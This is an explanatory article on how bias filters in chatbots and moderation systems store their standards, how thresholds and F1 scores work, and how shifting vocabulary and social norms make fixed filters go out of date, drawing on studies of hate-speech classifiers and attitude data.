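# Keeping bias filters in step with changing social norms: offline updates and online detection in deployed language systems

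## What a bias filter is and where its standard is stored

A bias filter is the part of a language system that finds, blocks or rewrites output judged biased against a social group, or makes such output less likely to appear. Companies fit these filters to chatbots, and social media platforms run similar ones on users' posts. Every bias filter applies a standard, which is a rule or shared judgement about which texts count as biased at a given time and place. Vocabulary changes, and so do people's views of existing words, but a filter usually keeps applying the standard its makers gave it until somebody changes it. How much work that takes depends on where the standard is stored. If it is a line in a list, an employee can delete it in a minute. It is harder to change when it is spread across billions of numbers inside a neural network, because nobody can locate it.

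### Bias, toxicity and hate speech

In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that arises from historical and structural differences in power. They distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly (as a résumé screener might), from representational harms, where the language itself portrays a group negatively or leaves it out. Filters on chatbot output deal mostly with representational harms.

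Stereotyping and demeaning are the most familiar of these. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give "Gay men are not very masculine" as a stereotype. The sentence treats members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and makes the trait a mark of who really belongs. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" is demeaning because it lowers a group's standing without offering a mark of membership. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as negative, while Corvi and colleagues also count positive and neutral ones, such as the "model minority" myth. A filter built on the narrower definition would let flattering stereotypes through.

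Unequal treatment is harder to see, because it may not show in any single text. In an example from Gallegos and colleagues, a model gives a male data engineer tips on finding useful data sources, but advises a female data engineer to develop technical skills. Either answer alone would pass as ordinary career advice, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing the two.

All of these definitions contain a value judgement, which researchers have often left unstated. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent normative motive; many of those were about system performance. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Researchers also used the term "racial bias" for different problems, including models that associate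 African American names with unpleasant words and toxicity detectors that score African American English as more offensive than other English. The detector example is especially relevant here because the filter itself is the source of the bias. Blodgett and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a system's behaviour biased should say why it is harmful, in what ways and to whom. Gallegos and colleagues add that the right specification of fairness is "non-static".

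Toxicity differs from bias in that it doesn't have to involve a social group. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives the definition used by Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Researchers have used the service very widely, but it shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hate speech does involve a group. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity, and adds that it has no universal legal definition. For example, a restaurant review full of swearing is toxic but not hateful, while a polite paragraph on why women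 make better nurses than surgeons is biased but not toxic.

In practice, the terms overlap. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, defines "hate speech" in nearly the same words that Gallegos and colleagues use for "toxicity". A reader comparing two filters should first check how each defines its categories.

Most of the evidence on how filters age comes from toxicity and hate-speech detection. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested twenty language models on evolving hate speech, and *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text written far from their training period. This evidence applies most directly to slurs and open abuse, and less to polite stereotypes, which these detectors often miss even when new. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five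 commercial moderation services and found that Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in a collection of long, explicit comments, but 55% in a collection centred on implicit hate and stereotypes. A detector that reads one text at a time also cannot detect the bias in the example of the two data engineers. Claims about how fast a stereotype filter or a fairness filter becomes outdated are therefore mostly extrapolation.

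### One reply, four places to act

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to start out as a data engineer. Developers and operators can keep bias out of the reply at four points, and Gallegos and colleagues organize the literature on reducing bias by these points.

The earliest is the training data, months before she types anything. Developers can remove or reweight some of the text, or add new text, such as copies of existing sentences with the genders swapped. Next come the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts: developers can add a penalty for biased behaviour to the training objective, or retrain only a chosen part of the network. Once the model is in service, it writes its reply by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, and a filter can step in there, lowering the probability of some continuations without any retraining. Finally, a separate program can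 read the finished text and block or rewrite it. (Some systems also check her question before the model answers it.)

A program that reads only the reply is a poor place to store the standard in this case, because it finds nothing to flag in advice to develop technical skills. Developers can build the comparison between men and women into the training data by supplying both versions of the question, but they then have to retrain the model whenever they want to change the standard for that comparison.

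### Four filters and their standards

The simplest filter is a word list, and its standard is its entries. Anyone with access can read, add or remove them. In an example from Microsoft's Azure service, a custom blocklist contains a pattern that matches three written variants of a Chinese phrase. The list blocked a text that the service's own classifiers for hate and self-harm had both rated "safe". But a word list matches words regardless of context, so it treats the same word identically in a threat, a dictionary and a joke between friends.

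A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled acceptable or not, picking up whatever patterns separate the two groups. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". Its standard is stored in the labels and in the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Labels reflect the beliefs of the people who assign them, even when no policy states those beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to let anti-Black remarks pass and to mark African American English as toxic. To change what a classifier has learned, its owner has to collect new labels and retrain it.

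With a debiased model there is no separate filter to inspect. Its makers have adjusted the language model itself so that it produces less biased text, and the standard ends up in the weights. It may start out quite explicit. One criterion in the survey by Gallegos and colleagues requires that a neutral word be equally likely whichever group the text is about:

P(w | Aᵢ) = P(w | Aⱼ) for every w in W

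Here Aᵢ and Aⱼ are words that refer to two different groups, and W is the set of neutral words. If "ambitious" is in W, the model should be as likely to write it about a woman as about a man. Someone has to choose the words in W, and Gallegos and colleagues say this choice depends on "some subjective worldview". The trained model contains no copy of W that an operator could edit.

A guard model is a separate language model that classifies the inputs or outputs of another, and its standard can be written in ordinary prose. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set out the pattern that many later systems follow. The guard receives a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each, then the conversation, then an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category. The probability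 of that first word also serves as a score. To make the model attend to the list it was given, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the instructions in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe".

Small differences in a policy's wording can change what it prohibits. The 2023 Llama Guard policy put statements that "contain slurs" under violence and hate. The later Llama Guard 3 takes its categories from an industry-wide list that defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people. A reclaimed slur, a derogatory term that members of the targeted group have taken up for their own use, breaks the 2023 rule. Chance and Chang (2026) argue in *Policy Over Purpose* that it should pass under the later wording when group members use it among themselves.

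Some guard models keep their standard where an operator cannot reach it. Of those Chance and Chang compared, ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a written policy along with each text. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from data organised under 13 kinds of harm, but it gives only yes-or-no verdicts, without naming the kind of harm. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation has published category definitions, but outsiders cannot see its decision boundary. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) criticises guard models with fixed categories because, much like older classifiers, they need new labels or retraining to add a category. Even when a guard model reads a written policy each time, its weights still hold habits from training, so rewriting the policy may not fully change its verdicts.

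### Scores, thresholds and F1

Most classifiers, and many guard models, produce a score between 0 and 1. The operator turns this score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the filter acts on every text that scores above it. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this method with spam email, and it applies directly to bias filters. For a bias filter, a false positive is an acceptable text that it flags, and a false negative is a biased text that it lets through.

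In an invented example, a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, and human reviewers judge 50 of them biased. The table shows how one classifier might label these replies at two thresholds.

| Reviewers' judgement and filter's action | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, flagged (true positive) | 40 | 25 |
| Biased, passed (false negative) | 10 | 25 |
| Acceptable, flagged (false positive) | 60 | 10 |
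| Acceptable, passed (true negative) | 890 | 940 |

At 0.5 the filter catches 40 of the 50 biased replies, so its recall is 0.80. But it flags 100 replies to do so, and only 40 of those deserve it, which makes its precision 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lifts precision to 0.71 and drops recall to 0.50. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

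F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 0.53 at the lower threshold and 0.59 at the higher one. Accuracy would be misleading here because the filter classifies 93% of replies correctly at a threshold of 0.5, while a filter that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly. Google advises against relying on accuracy for this reason when the thing to be detected is rare.

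F1 weighs both kinds of error in a fixed way, which may not suit every operator. Someone running a children's tutor might accept the 60 false alarms, but someone running a forum where people discuss discrimination they have suffered probably would not. The counts also depend on the reviewers' judgments. If the reviewers reassessed the same 1,000 replies in five years and judged 80 of them biased, the F1 would change even though the filter's scores had stayed the same.

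A badly placed threshold can make a decent classifier perform poorly. Hartmann and colleagues found that on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, for an accuracy of 61.6%. Yet its AUC, which measures how well the scores rank hateful texts above harmless ones regardless of the threshold, was 82.9%. The scores therefore contained much of the information needed to separate the two groups, but it was lost when the threshold was applied.

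A filter's threshold can also let through content that its written standard defines as harmful. Microsoft grades text in its "Hate and Fairness" category as safe, low, medium or high, and lists stereotypes and prejudiced views under "low". *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* gives the default setting as medium, so content graded low, including most stereotypes, passes unless the operator changes the setting.

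### Three meanings of "online"

Writers on filters use the word "online" for three practices that are easy to confuse, and only two of them change the standard.

Online detection means checking text for bias while the system is still generating it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses "online" in this sense, for safeguards that make decisions during decoding, the step-by-step production of a reply. Most openly available guard models wait until the reply is complete, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which presents a version that classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking at the end of each sentence instead, because a single token often provides too little information and a check of the finished reply comes too late to interrupt it. Checking text earlier does not update the standard a detector applies, which may still be three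 years old.

An operator can change a deployed filter's standard without changing the model's weights by adding a blocklist entry, moving a threshold, or rewriting the text given to a policy-reading filter, a guard model that reads the written standard each time it makes a judgment. OpenAI takes the last approach with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

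Online learning goes further and changes the model or filter itself while it is in service, using data such as users' ratings or reports. The standard shifts depending on who sends the data, and it can change without anyone writing down the new standard or noticing it.

The alternative to a live change is an offline update, in which the operator makes and tests a change outside the live service and then releases it as a new version. Operators usually retrain classifiers on fresh labels this way. Even a very small change, such as a new blocklist entry, is an offline update if the operator tries it on stored text and ships it with the next release. It is a live edit if it takes effect as soon as someone saves it.

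## How the standard of bias changes over time and between cultures

A bias filter can fall behind in two ways. People may start writing things that its makers never saw, or they may start judging familiar texts differently. Statisticians separate these by splitting one probability into two. If x is a text and y is a reader's judgement of it, biased or acceptable, then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

Language change alters P(x), how often a text x occurs, while norm change alters P(y|x), the probability that someone who reads the text reaches judgement y.

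A rise in complaints about a phrase doesn't by itself show that readers' standard of bias has changed, because complaints also rise when the phrase becomes more common. Suppose a phrase appears in 10 of every 1,000 comments on a forum, and each comment has one reader. If 30% of readers find the phrase biased and complain, the forum gets 3 complaints. That number rises to 9 if the phrase becomes three times as common, or if it stays equally rare but 90% of readers now object. A filter that passes the phrase is still right by most readers' standard in the first case, but wrong in the second.

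Posts that mock people as "snowflakes" for being easily offended are an example of language change. These posts are new texts that use the word in a newer sense, and sentences that use it about the weather are still harmless. An old news report that calls a politician "a homosexual" is an example of norm change, because the text has not changed but many readers now object to the noun.

Whether readers' judgement has shifted or the texts are new depends on how much x contains. If x is only the words "what a snowflake", readers' judgement of it has shifted, because they now know an insult that earlier readers did not. If x also includes the photograph or argument that the comment answers, the insults are new texts. Anyone comparing judgements across years therefore has to keep the amount of context the same.

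### Ordinary words that become insults

Words like "snowflake" are hard to filter because their harmless sense is still in use alongside the insulting one. The lexicon *HALTT* collects English words of this kind. Its compilers started from nine existing lists of abusive words and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Terms left |
|---|---|
| Combine the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Drop plurals, very short words and words without a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
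| Keep words with both an offensive and a neutral sense that occur in old and modern text | 2,503 |
| Have a language model judge the definitions with the word itself hidden | 522 |
| Have two models judge each word as an early-20th-century linguist and as a modern one | 23 |
| Read the definitions and a sample of real uses | 19 |

The 19 remaining terms, including "karen", "ratchet" and "pansy", have 117 senses in total, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. The compilers searched more than 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 for older uses. For modern uses, they searched about 50 million posts from 2001 to 2024, nearly all from extremist forums.

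The compilers did not trust a language model to decide on its own which words had changed. Models learn mostly from recent web text, and their developers then train them to follow modern moderation rules. As a result, the models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. To avoid this, the compilers hid the word and gave the model only the dictionary definitions. Adding even a few illustrative quotations spoiled the test, because the model then kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words.

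The next stage did rely on what the models had learned about the past, and their answers were unstable. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they picked out, and runs of two different models shared about 5%. The compilers ran each model ten times, pooled its answers and kept the words that both models had found. They then read up to ten uses of each word in each collection. These steps make the final list more credible than any single run, but the instability is a reason to doubt a chatbot's answer when someone asks it only once whether a phrase was acceptable in 1920.

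All 19 words moved from neutral to offensive, which the compilers attribute to their sources. Newspaper editors kept most insults out of print, while extremist forums are full of them. English speakers used "swine" as an insult long before 1964, for example. The collections also leave a gap between 1964 and 2001, so *HALTT* is better evidence that a word has two senses than of when it gained the second.

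### Terms that people replace or reclaim

When a polite name for a group becomes unacceptable, writers adopt another. "Homosexual" was once the standard term in newspapers, and "gay" has largely replaced it. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* tracks both words in the *New York Times* using word embeddings, which assign each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In 1986, the words nearest to "gay" included "homophobia" and "feminist". By 2015, the three words nearest to "gay" were "interracial", "sex" and "couples", while those nearest to "homosexual" were "premarital", "sexual" and "bestiality".

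"Gay" and "homosexual" had come to appear near different words, though both referred to the same people. The embeddings do not measure how readers felt about either word, and the difference may partly be a result of reporters replacing "homosexual" with "gay". Once reporters prefer "gay" in their own sentences, "homosexual" appears mainly in quotations, including those from opponents of gay rights, and its embedding reflects the vocabulary of those quotations.

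"Retarded", another of the words in *HALTT*, was originally a neutral medical term. Clinicians now say "intellectual disability". A replacement like this can become offensive too if contempt for the group persists, a cycle that the psychologist Steven Pinker named the euphemism treadmill. The cycle involves both kinds of change, because P(x) changes as writers adopt the new term and P(y|x) changes as readers come to resent the old one. For some years both terms are in use, and a person who uses the older one may mean no harm by it.

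Words can also become less offensive, as when a group reclaims a slur. "Queer" was mainly an insult for much of the twentieth century, until activists adopted it as a name for themselves, and universities now teach queer studies. Before a reclaimed slur becomes generally acceptable, its acceptability usually depends on who is speaking. The relevant probability is then closer to P(y|x, s), where s is the speaker. The same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, which is difficult for any filter that has only the text to detect. *HALTT* contains no reclaimed words, for the sourcing reasons given above, but it cites a 2026 research competition on detecting reclaimed slurs in LGBTQ contexts.

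### Wider ideas of harm

Norms can also change when people widen their idea of harm, which the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep. *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021) describes two forms of it. A concept can creep horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour, as when "bullying" came to include cyberbullying, or vertically, to milder cases, as when "trauma" came to include fairly common stressful events.

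Prejudice is the concept closest to a bias filter. Psychologists first used the word only for open hostility towards ethnic or racial groups. Later definitions also cover many other groups, unconscious prejudice, and attitudes expressed as condescension. Only the later definitions would make it easy to fault the chatbot's unequal advice to male and female data engineers.

To test whether such concepts had broadened, Vylomova and Haslam compared more than 800,000 abstracts of psychology papers with about 250,000 general American texts, covering 1970 to 2017. For each decade they sampled up to 50 sentences that used a concept, averaged the embeddings of the words around it, and measured how similar the sentences were to one another. Less similarity means people use the concept in more varied settings. By this measure "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" have broadened since the 1990s, but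 unevenly. The breadth of "prejudice" stayed fairly static, though it narrowed in the psychology abstracts during the 2010s and continued to widen in the general texts.

Vylomova and Haslam find signs of vertical creep, since "prejudice" moved closer to terms such as "micro-insult" in psychology. But "micro-insult" is also among the nearest neighbours of "prejudice" in their list for the 1980s. They started the model for each decade from embeddings trained on the whole collection, so later associations may have affected the results for earlier decades. The case for concept creep is therefore weaker for prejudice than for addiction or harassment. The variety of contexts in which a word appears is also a poor measure of severity. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) scores a word's breadth separately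 from its sentiment and emotional intensity.

A laboratory experiment gives cleaner evidence that judgements of the same item can change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of items and made one kind rarer as the series went on. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. The same happened with unethical requests and with blue dots, where participants began to call purple dots blue. The experimenters changed only how often each kind of item appeared, P(x), and how participants labelled a given item, P(y|x), changed too. The study did not test hate-speech labelling, but if labellers behave the same way, those on a platform that has removed its worst abuse will start flagging milder remarks even though nobody has told them to apply a stricter rule.

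### Attitudes since 1910

Longer records come from text and from attitude tests. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a separate set of embeddings for each decade of American English from 1910 to 1990. For a set W of neutral words, such as occupations, they calculated

bias(W) = average over w in W of ( ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖ )

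Here m is the average position of words for men, f is the average position of words for women, and ‖ ‖ is distance. A negative value means that the words in W lie closer to the words for men. Garg and colleagues checked the measure against census data. A score of −0.05 for an occupation corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women, whichever decade the text came from.

The average score for occupations was negative throughout but moved steadily towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s. Adjectives about intelligence became more strongly associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while those about appearance showed no significant trend. Stereotypes of Asian Americans changed in content. The adjectives most tied to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. In the *New York Times* between 1988 and 2005, however, words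 about Islam moved closer to words about terrorism after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after September 11, 2001.

These are measurements of P(x). They show what people wrote about each group, but not whether readers in 1910 would have called "barbaric" biased. A language model trained on the same text would learn the same associations.

Attitude tests come a little closer to measuring the norm. The website Project Implicit asks visitors which of two groups they prefer, on a scale from −3 to +3. It also runs the Implicit Association Test, which measures whether people sort words and pictures faster when, for example, "thin" shares a key with "good" than when "fat" does. On both measures, zero is neutral and positive scores favour the socially dominant group. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed more than 7.1 million American tests from 2007 to 2020 in the 2022 instalment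 of *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*. Self-reported (explicit) bias fell by between 22% for age and 98% for race. Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability and body weight.

Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed 2.5 million more American respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that the decline had reversed, with bias increasing for all seven attitudes tested on both implicit and explicit measures. The scores themselves changed much less than some of the percentage increases suggest, such as 108% for explicit skin-tone bias and 79% for explicit racial bias.

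| Attitude | Implicit: 2007 | 2021 | 2024 | Explicit: 2007 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Skin tone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Disability | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The large percentages come from dividing small changes by starting values near zero. The 79% rise in racial bias is a move of 0.03 on a seven-point scale, from a slight average preference for Black people to almost exact neutrality. Most scores for sexuality, race and skin tone remain well below those of 2007. Still, the changes went in the opposite direction from what models fitted to the earlier data had forecast. The models predicted that implicit sexuality bias would fall to 0.06 by the end of 2024, but it rose to 0.12.

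Explicit bias on sexuality barely changed on average, but it rose from 0.82 to 1.11 among conservatives and fell from −0.38 to −0.45 among liberals. A filter fitted to the national average in 2024 would have matched neither group's views. Younger respondents, whose bias had declined fastest before 2020, then showed some of the fastest increases. Their implicit bias on sexuality rose from 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.27 for older respondents.

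Project Implicit's visitors are volunteers. About two-thirds are women, and most are college-educated. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the data to keep the mix of respondents constant from year to year. This makes the trend more trustworthy, but the visitors are still not a representative sample of Americans.

Preferring one group to another is also different from judging a sentence about a group, but the two may be linked. The University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) quotes researchers who think the earlier American decline in self-reported bias probably reflects "changing norms about the acceptability of expressing negativity toward stigmatized groups". If they are right, the explicit scores partly record what people feel free to say, which is close to what a bias filter has to judge. But an operator cannot learn from the scores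 which sentences have become more or less acceptable.

### Disagreement between and within countries

People in different places disagree about the same texts even in the same year. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and grouped the countries into eight regions. The participants rated 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each comment. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in the region covering China and its neighbours (both 0.80). The differences were significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

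Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and half used their own. The definition reduced the differences between regions but did not eliminate them. All the participants read English well, which probably makes them more alike than people from their countries generally are, so the study may understate the differences between cultures.

Yet region and country explained very little of the variation in ratings. Davani and colleagues attribute 0.7% of it to region, 2.9% to country and 39.5% to differences between individuals. Some of the individual differences probably come from how people use a five-point scale, since one person may choose "very" where another with the same opinion chooses "somewhat". Some come from moral outlook, as people who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings.

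*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement within each region in the same data. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures exaggerate everyday disagreement, because half the comments came from a pool that earlier raters had found hard to judge. But regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, which are the comments a bias filter is meant to assess.

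Other projects report far more agreement. For *HateDay* (2024), 36 annotators labelled random tweets, with three people for each language or country and 20,000 tweets per group. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. High agreement is expected because most random tweets are uncontroversial. The annotators also had to follow detailed written guidelines strictly, whereas Davani and colleagues wanted their participants' own views. Agreement under guidelines shows that people can apply somebody else's standard consistently, whether or not they share it.

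The comments in the studies by Davani and colleagues came from collections that Jigsaw had published with labels in 2018 and 2019. Those original labels correlated only weakly with the majority ratings from regions such as sub-Saharan Africa. The new ratings also came years later, from different people answering a different question, so the weak correlation is not enough to separate the effect of place from the effect of time.

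In one comment in the collection, the writer complains about transgender athletes and adds that such a thing was unheard of 20 years ago. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries rated the comment offensive, but majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Chinese region did not, so the eight regions are tied. A filter built with labellers in Toronto may therefore block the comment, while one built with labellers in Amsterdam may let it through. Davani and colleagues decline to call any culture's labels more correct than another's, and the American attitude data suggest that even a clear majority in one country may not last. Because no single place or date determines the correct label for such a comment, a label is hard to interpret without a record of who gave it, where, when and under what definition.

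## How a fixed filter goes out of date

Both language change and norm change can lead a trained classifier into errors, because its standard stops changing when its training ends.

### From old labels to new errors

Suppose a developer in Britain builds a filter for forum posts in 2012. She pays people to label 20,000 posts as biased or acceptable. In these posts, "gammon" always means ham, and "queer" appears mostly in abuse, partly because she found many of the posts by searching for slurs. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the biased posts from the acceptable ones, and individual words are often enough to do that. She then tries several score thresholds on posts she had set aside, keeps the one with the best F1, and deploys the filter.

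Six years later, people are using "gammon" as an insult for older white men with right-wing views. The filter gives their posts a low score and lets them through. It also blocks an advertisement for a "queer reading group", which most readers now find inoffensive.

Moving the threshold can't correct both errors. Lowering it would catch some of the new insults but block more reading groups, and raising it would do the opposite. The scores are in the wrong order, so the developer needs new labels.

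Real classifiers rely on individual words in this way. *HALTT* cites a 2019 study by Wiegand and colleagues in which words for social groups led classifiers to flag harmless sentences. Word lists have the same weakness in a cruder form, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) criticises large platforms for depending on lists compiled in advance.

### Twenty models and six years of Reddit posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models for this kind of failure, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a collection of online attacks in Singapore, dated 2017 to 2022, and calculated F1 for each year. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its last column comes from a second experiment, on new words.

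| Model | F1, hateful posts: 2017 | 2022 | F1, non-hateful posts: 2017 | 2022 | Verdicts changed by a new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 14.9% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 14.1% |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 3.5% |
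| RoBERTa, round 4 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 6.5% |

F1 on hateful posts was lower in 2022 than in 2017 for 15 of the 20 models. GPT-4o had the best average, but its score on hateful posts fell every year. Over the same period, F1 on non-hateful posts rose for 19 of the 20. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models miss newer insults because they rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, which are more common in their training data.

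Training on harder examples did not help. Four of the models are successive versions of one classifier, RoBERTa. Between versions, people wrote texts meant to fool the current one, and its developers added those texts to the training data. The first version averaged 0.60 over the six years and both classes, while the next three averaged 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59. Texts written to fool a classifier may be too unlike ordinary posts to help.

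Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled texts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues therefore checked whether models ranked similarly on four well-known hate-speech benchmarks and on the Reddit posts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations between the Reddit ranking and the four benchmark rankings ran from −0.15 to −0.28, whereas the benchmark rankings correlated with one another at 0.36 on average.

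Twenty models are too few to establish that models with good benchmark scores cope worse with change. For HateCheck, one of the benchmarks, the correlation is −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.59 to 0.13. The intervals for the other three benchmarks also include zero. The results are evidence against a strong positive correlation, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on these posts. It is less clear whether the dates of the posts are the reason. The Reddit ranking uses each model's average over the six years, so a model can rank high even if its scores vary from year to year. A mismatch could equally come from the source of the posts or their subjects.

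The experiment on new words isolates language change better. It uses 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that differ in one word. In the second sentence of each pair, a neologism from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling", replaces an older word with the same meaning. A filter should therefore give both sentences the same verdict. Six of the models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. Perspective changed only 2.9% of its verdicts and also had the highest F1, at 0.71. (A few models never changed their verdict, but mostly because they gave every sentence the same one.)

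Each neologism keeps the meaning of the word it replaces, so this experiment shows that unfamiliar vocabulary can change a model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. It doesn't test whether the model would detect a new slur. Some verdicts may also have changed because the text was reworded at all, since ordinary synonyms can affect a model's output.

### Scores that fall because hate is rarer

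A filter's F1 can fall because biased replies have become rarer, even if the filter handles each kind of reply as well as before. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot replies, the filter with a threshold of 0.5 caught 80% of the biased replies, wrongly flagged about 6% of the acceptable ones, and had an F1 of 0.53. Suppose that only 20 of the replies were biased instead of 50. At the same rates, the filter would catch 16 biased replies and wrongly flag about 62 acceptable ones, and its F1 would drop to 0.33.

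Something similar seems to have happened in the Reddit test. Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not report what share of the posts was hateful in each year, but it is possible to work it out from their scores. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled a post hateful. If q is the share of posts that really are non-hateful, a model like this has a precision of q and a recall of 1 on the non-hateful class, so

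F1 = 2q / (1 + q), and therefore q = F1 / (2 − F1)

The model's F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, which means the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%.

Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% of the harmless posts to 36%. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 31%, its F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.63. Most of the reported decline therefore comes from a change in the mix of posts, and the rest from extra false alarms. These figures do not suggest that GPT-4o was missing newer insults. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because GPT-4o was prompted to classify posts as "toxic" or "respectful", while the labels recorded hate.

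The posts' dates are also a problem, because a fixed filter goes out of date as it is applied to text written after its training, and most of these posts are older than the models. Where the models' training cutoffs are known, they are September 2021 or later.

The mix of hateful and other tweets also changed in an earlier Italian study. Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested them on about 2,000 tweets on immigration and minorities for each month from September 2018 to February 2019. F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.56 to 0.33 for AlBERTo, a language model for Italian, and from 0.54 to 0.26 for a simpler classifier. But the share of hateful tweets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, and that alone would have lowered the two scores to about 0.32 and 0.25. Both classifiers caught a larger share of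 the hateful tweets in the last month than in the first.

Florio and colleagues name the lower share of hate as a likely factor. They also say their annotators may have labelled the later tweets inconsistently, because the examples in the guidelines came from earlier years. If so, the older examples account for part of the apparent fall in hate.

### Old and recent training data compared

A change in the mix cannot explain a gap between two classifiers tested on the same data. Florio and colleagues compared two such versions of AlBERTo on the tweets from February 2019. The F1 score, averaged over both classes, was 0.59 for the version trained on the old tweets and 0.68 for the one trained on tweets from the previous five months. The topics had changed since the old tweets were written. In January, for example, Italian users were arguing about the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that the government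 refused to let into port. But the training sets differed in more than age, because Twitter's software had cut off the old tweets at 140 characters and delivered the recent ones, like the test tweets, in full.

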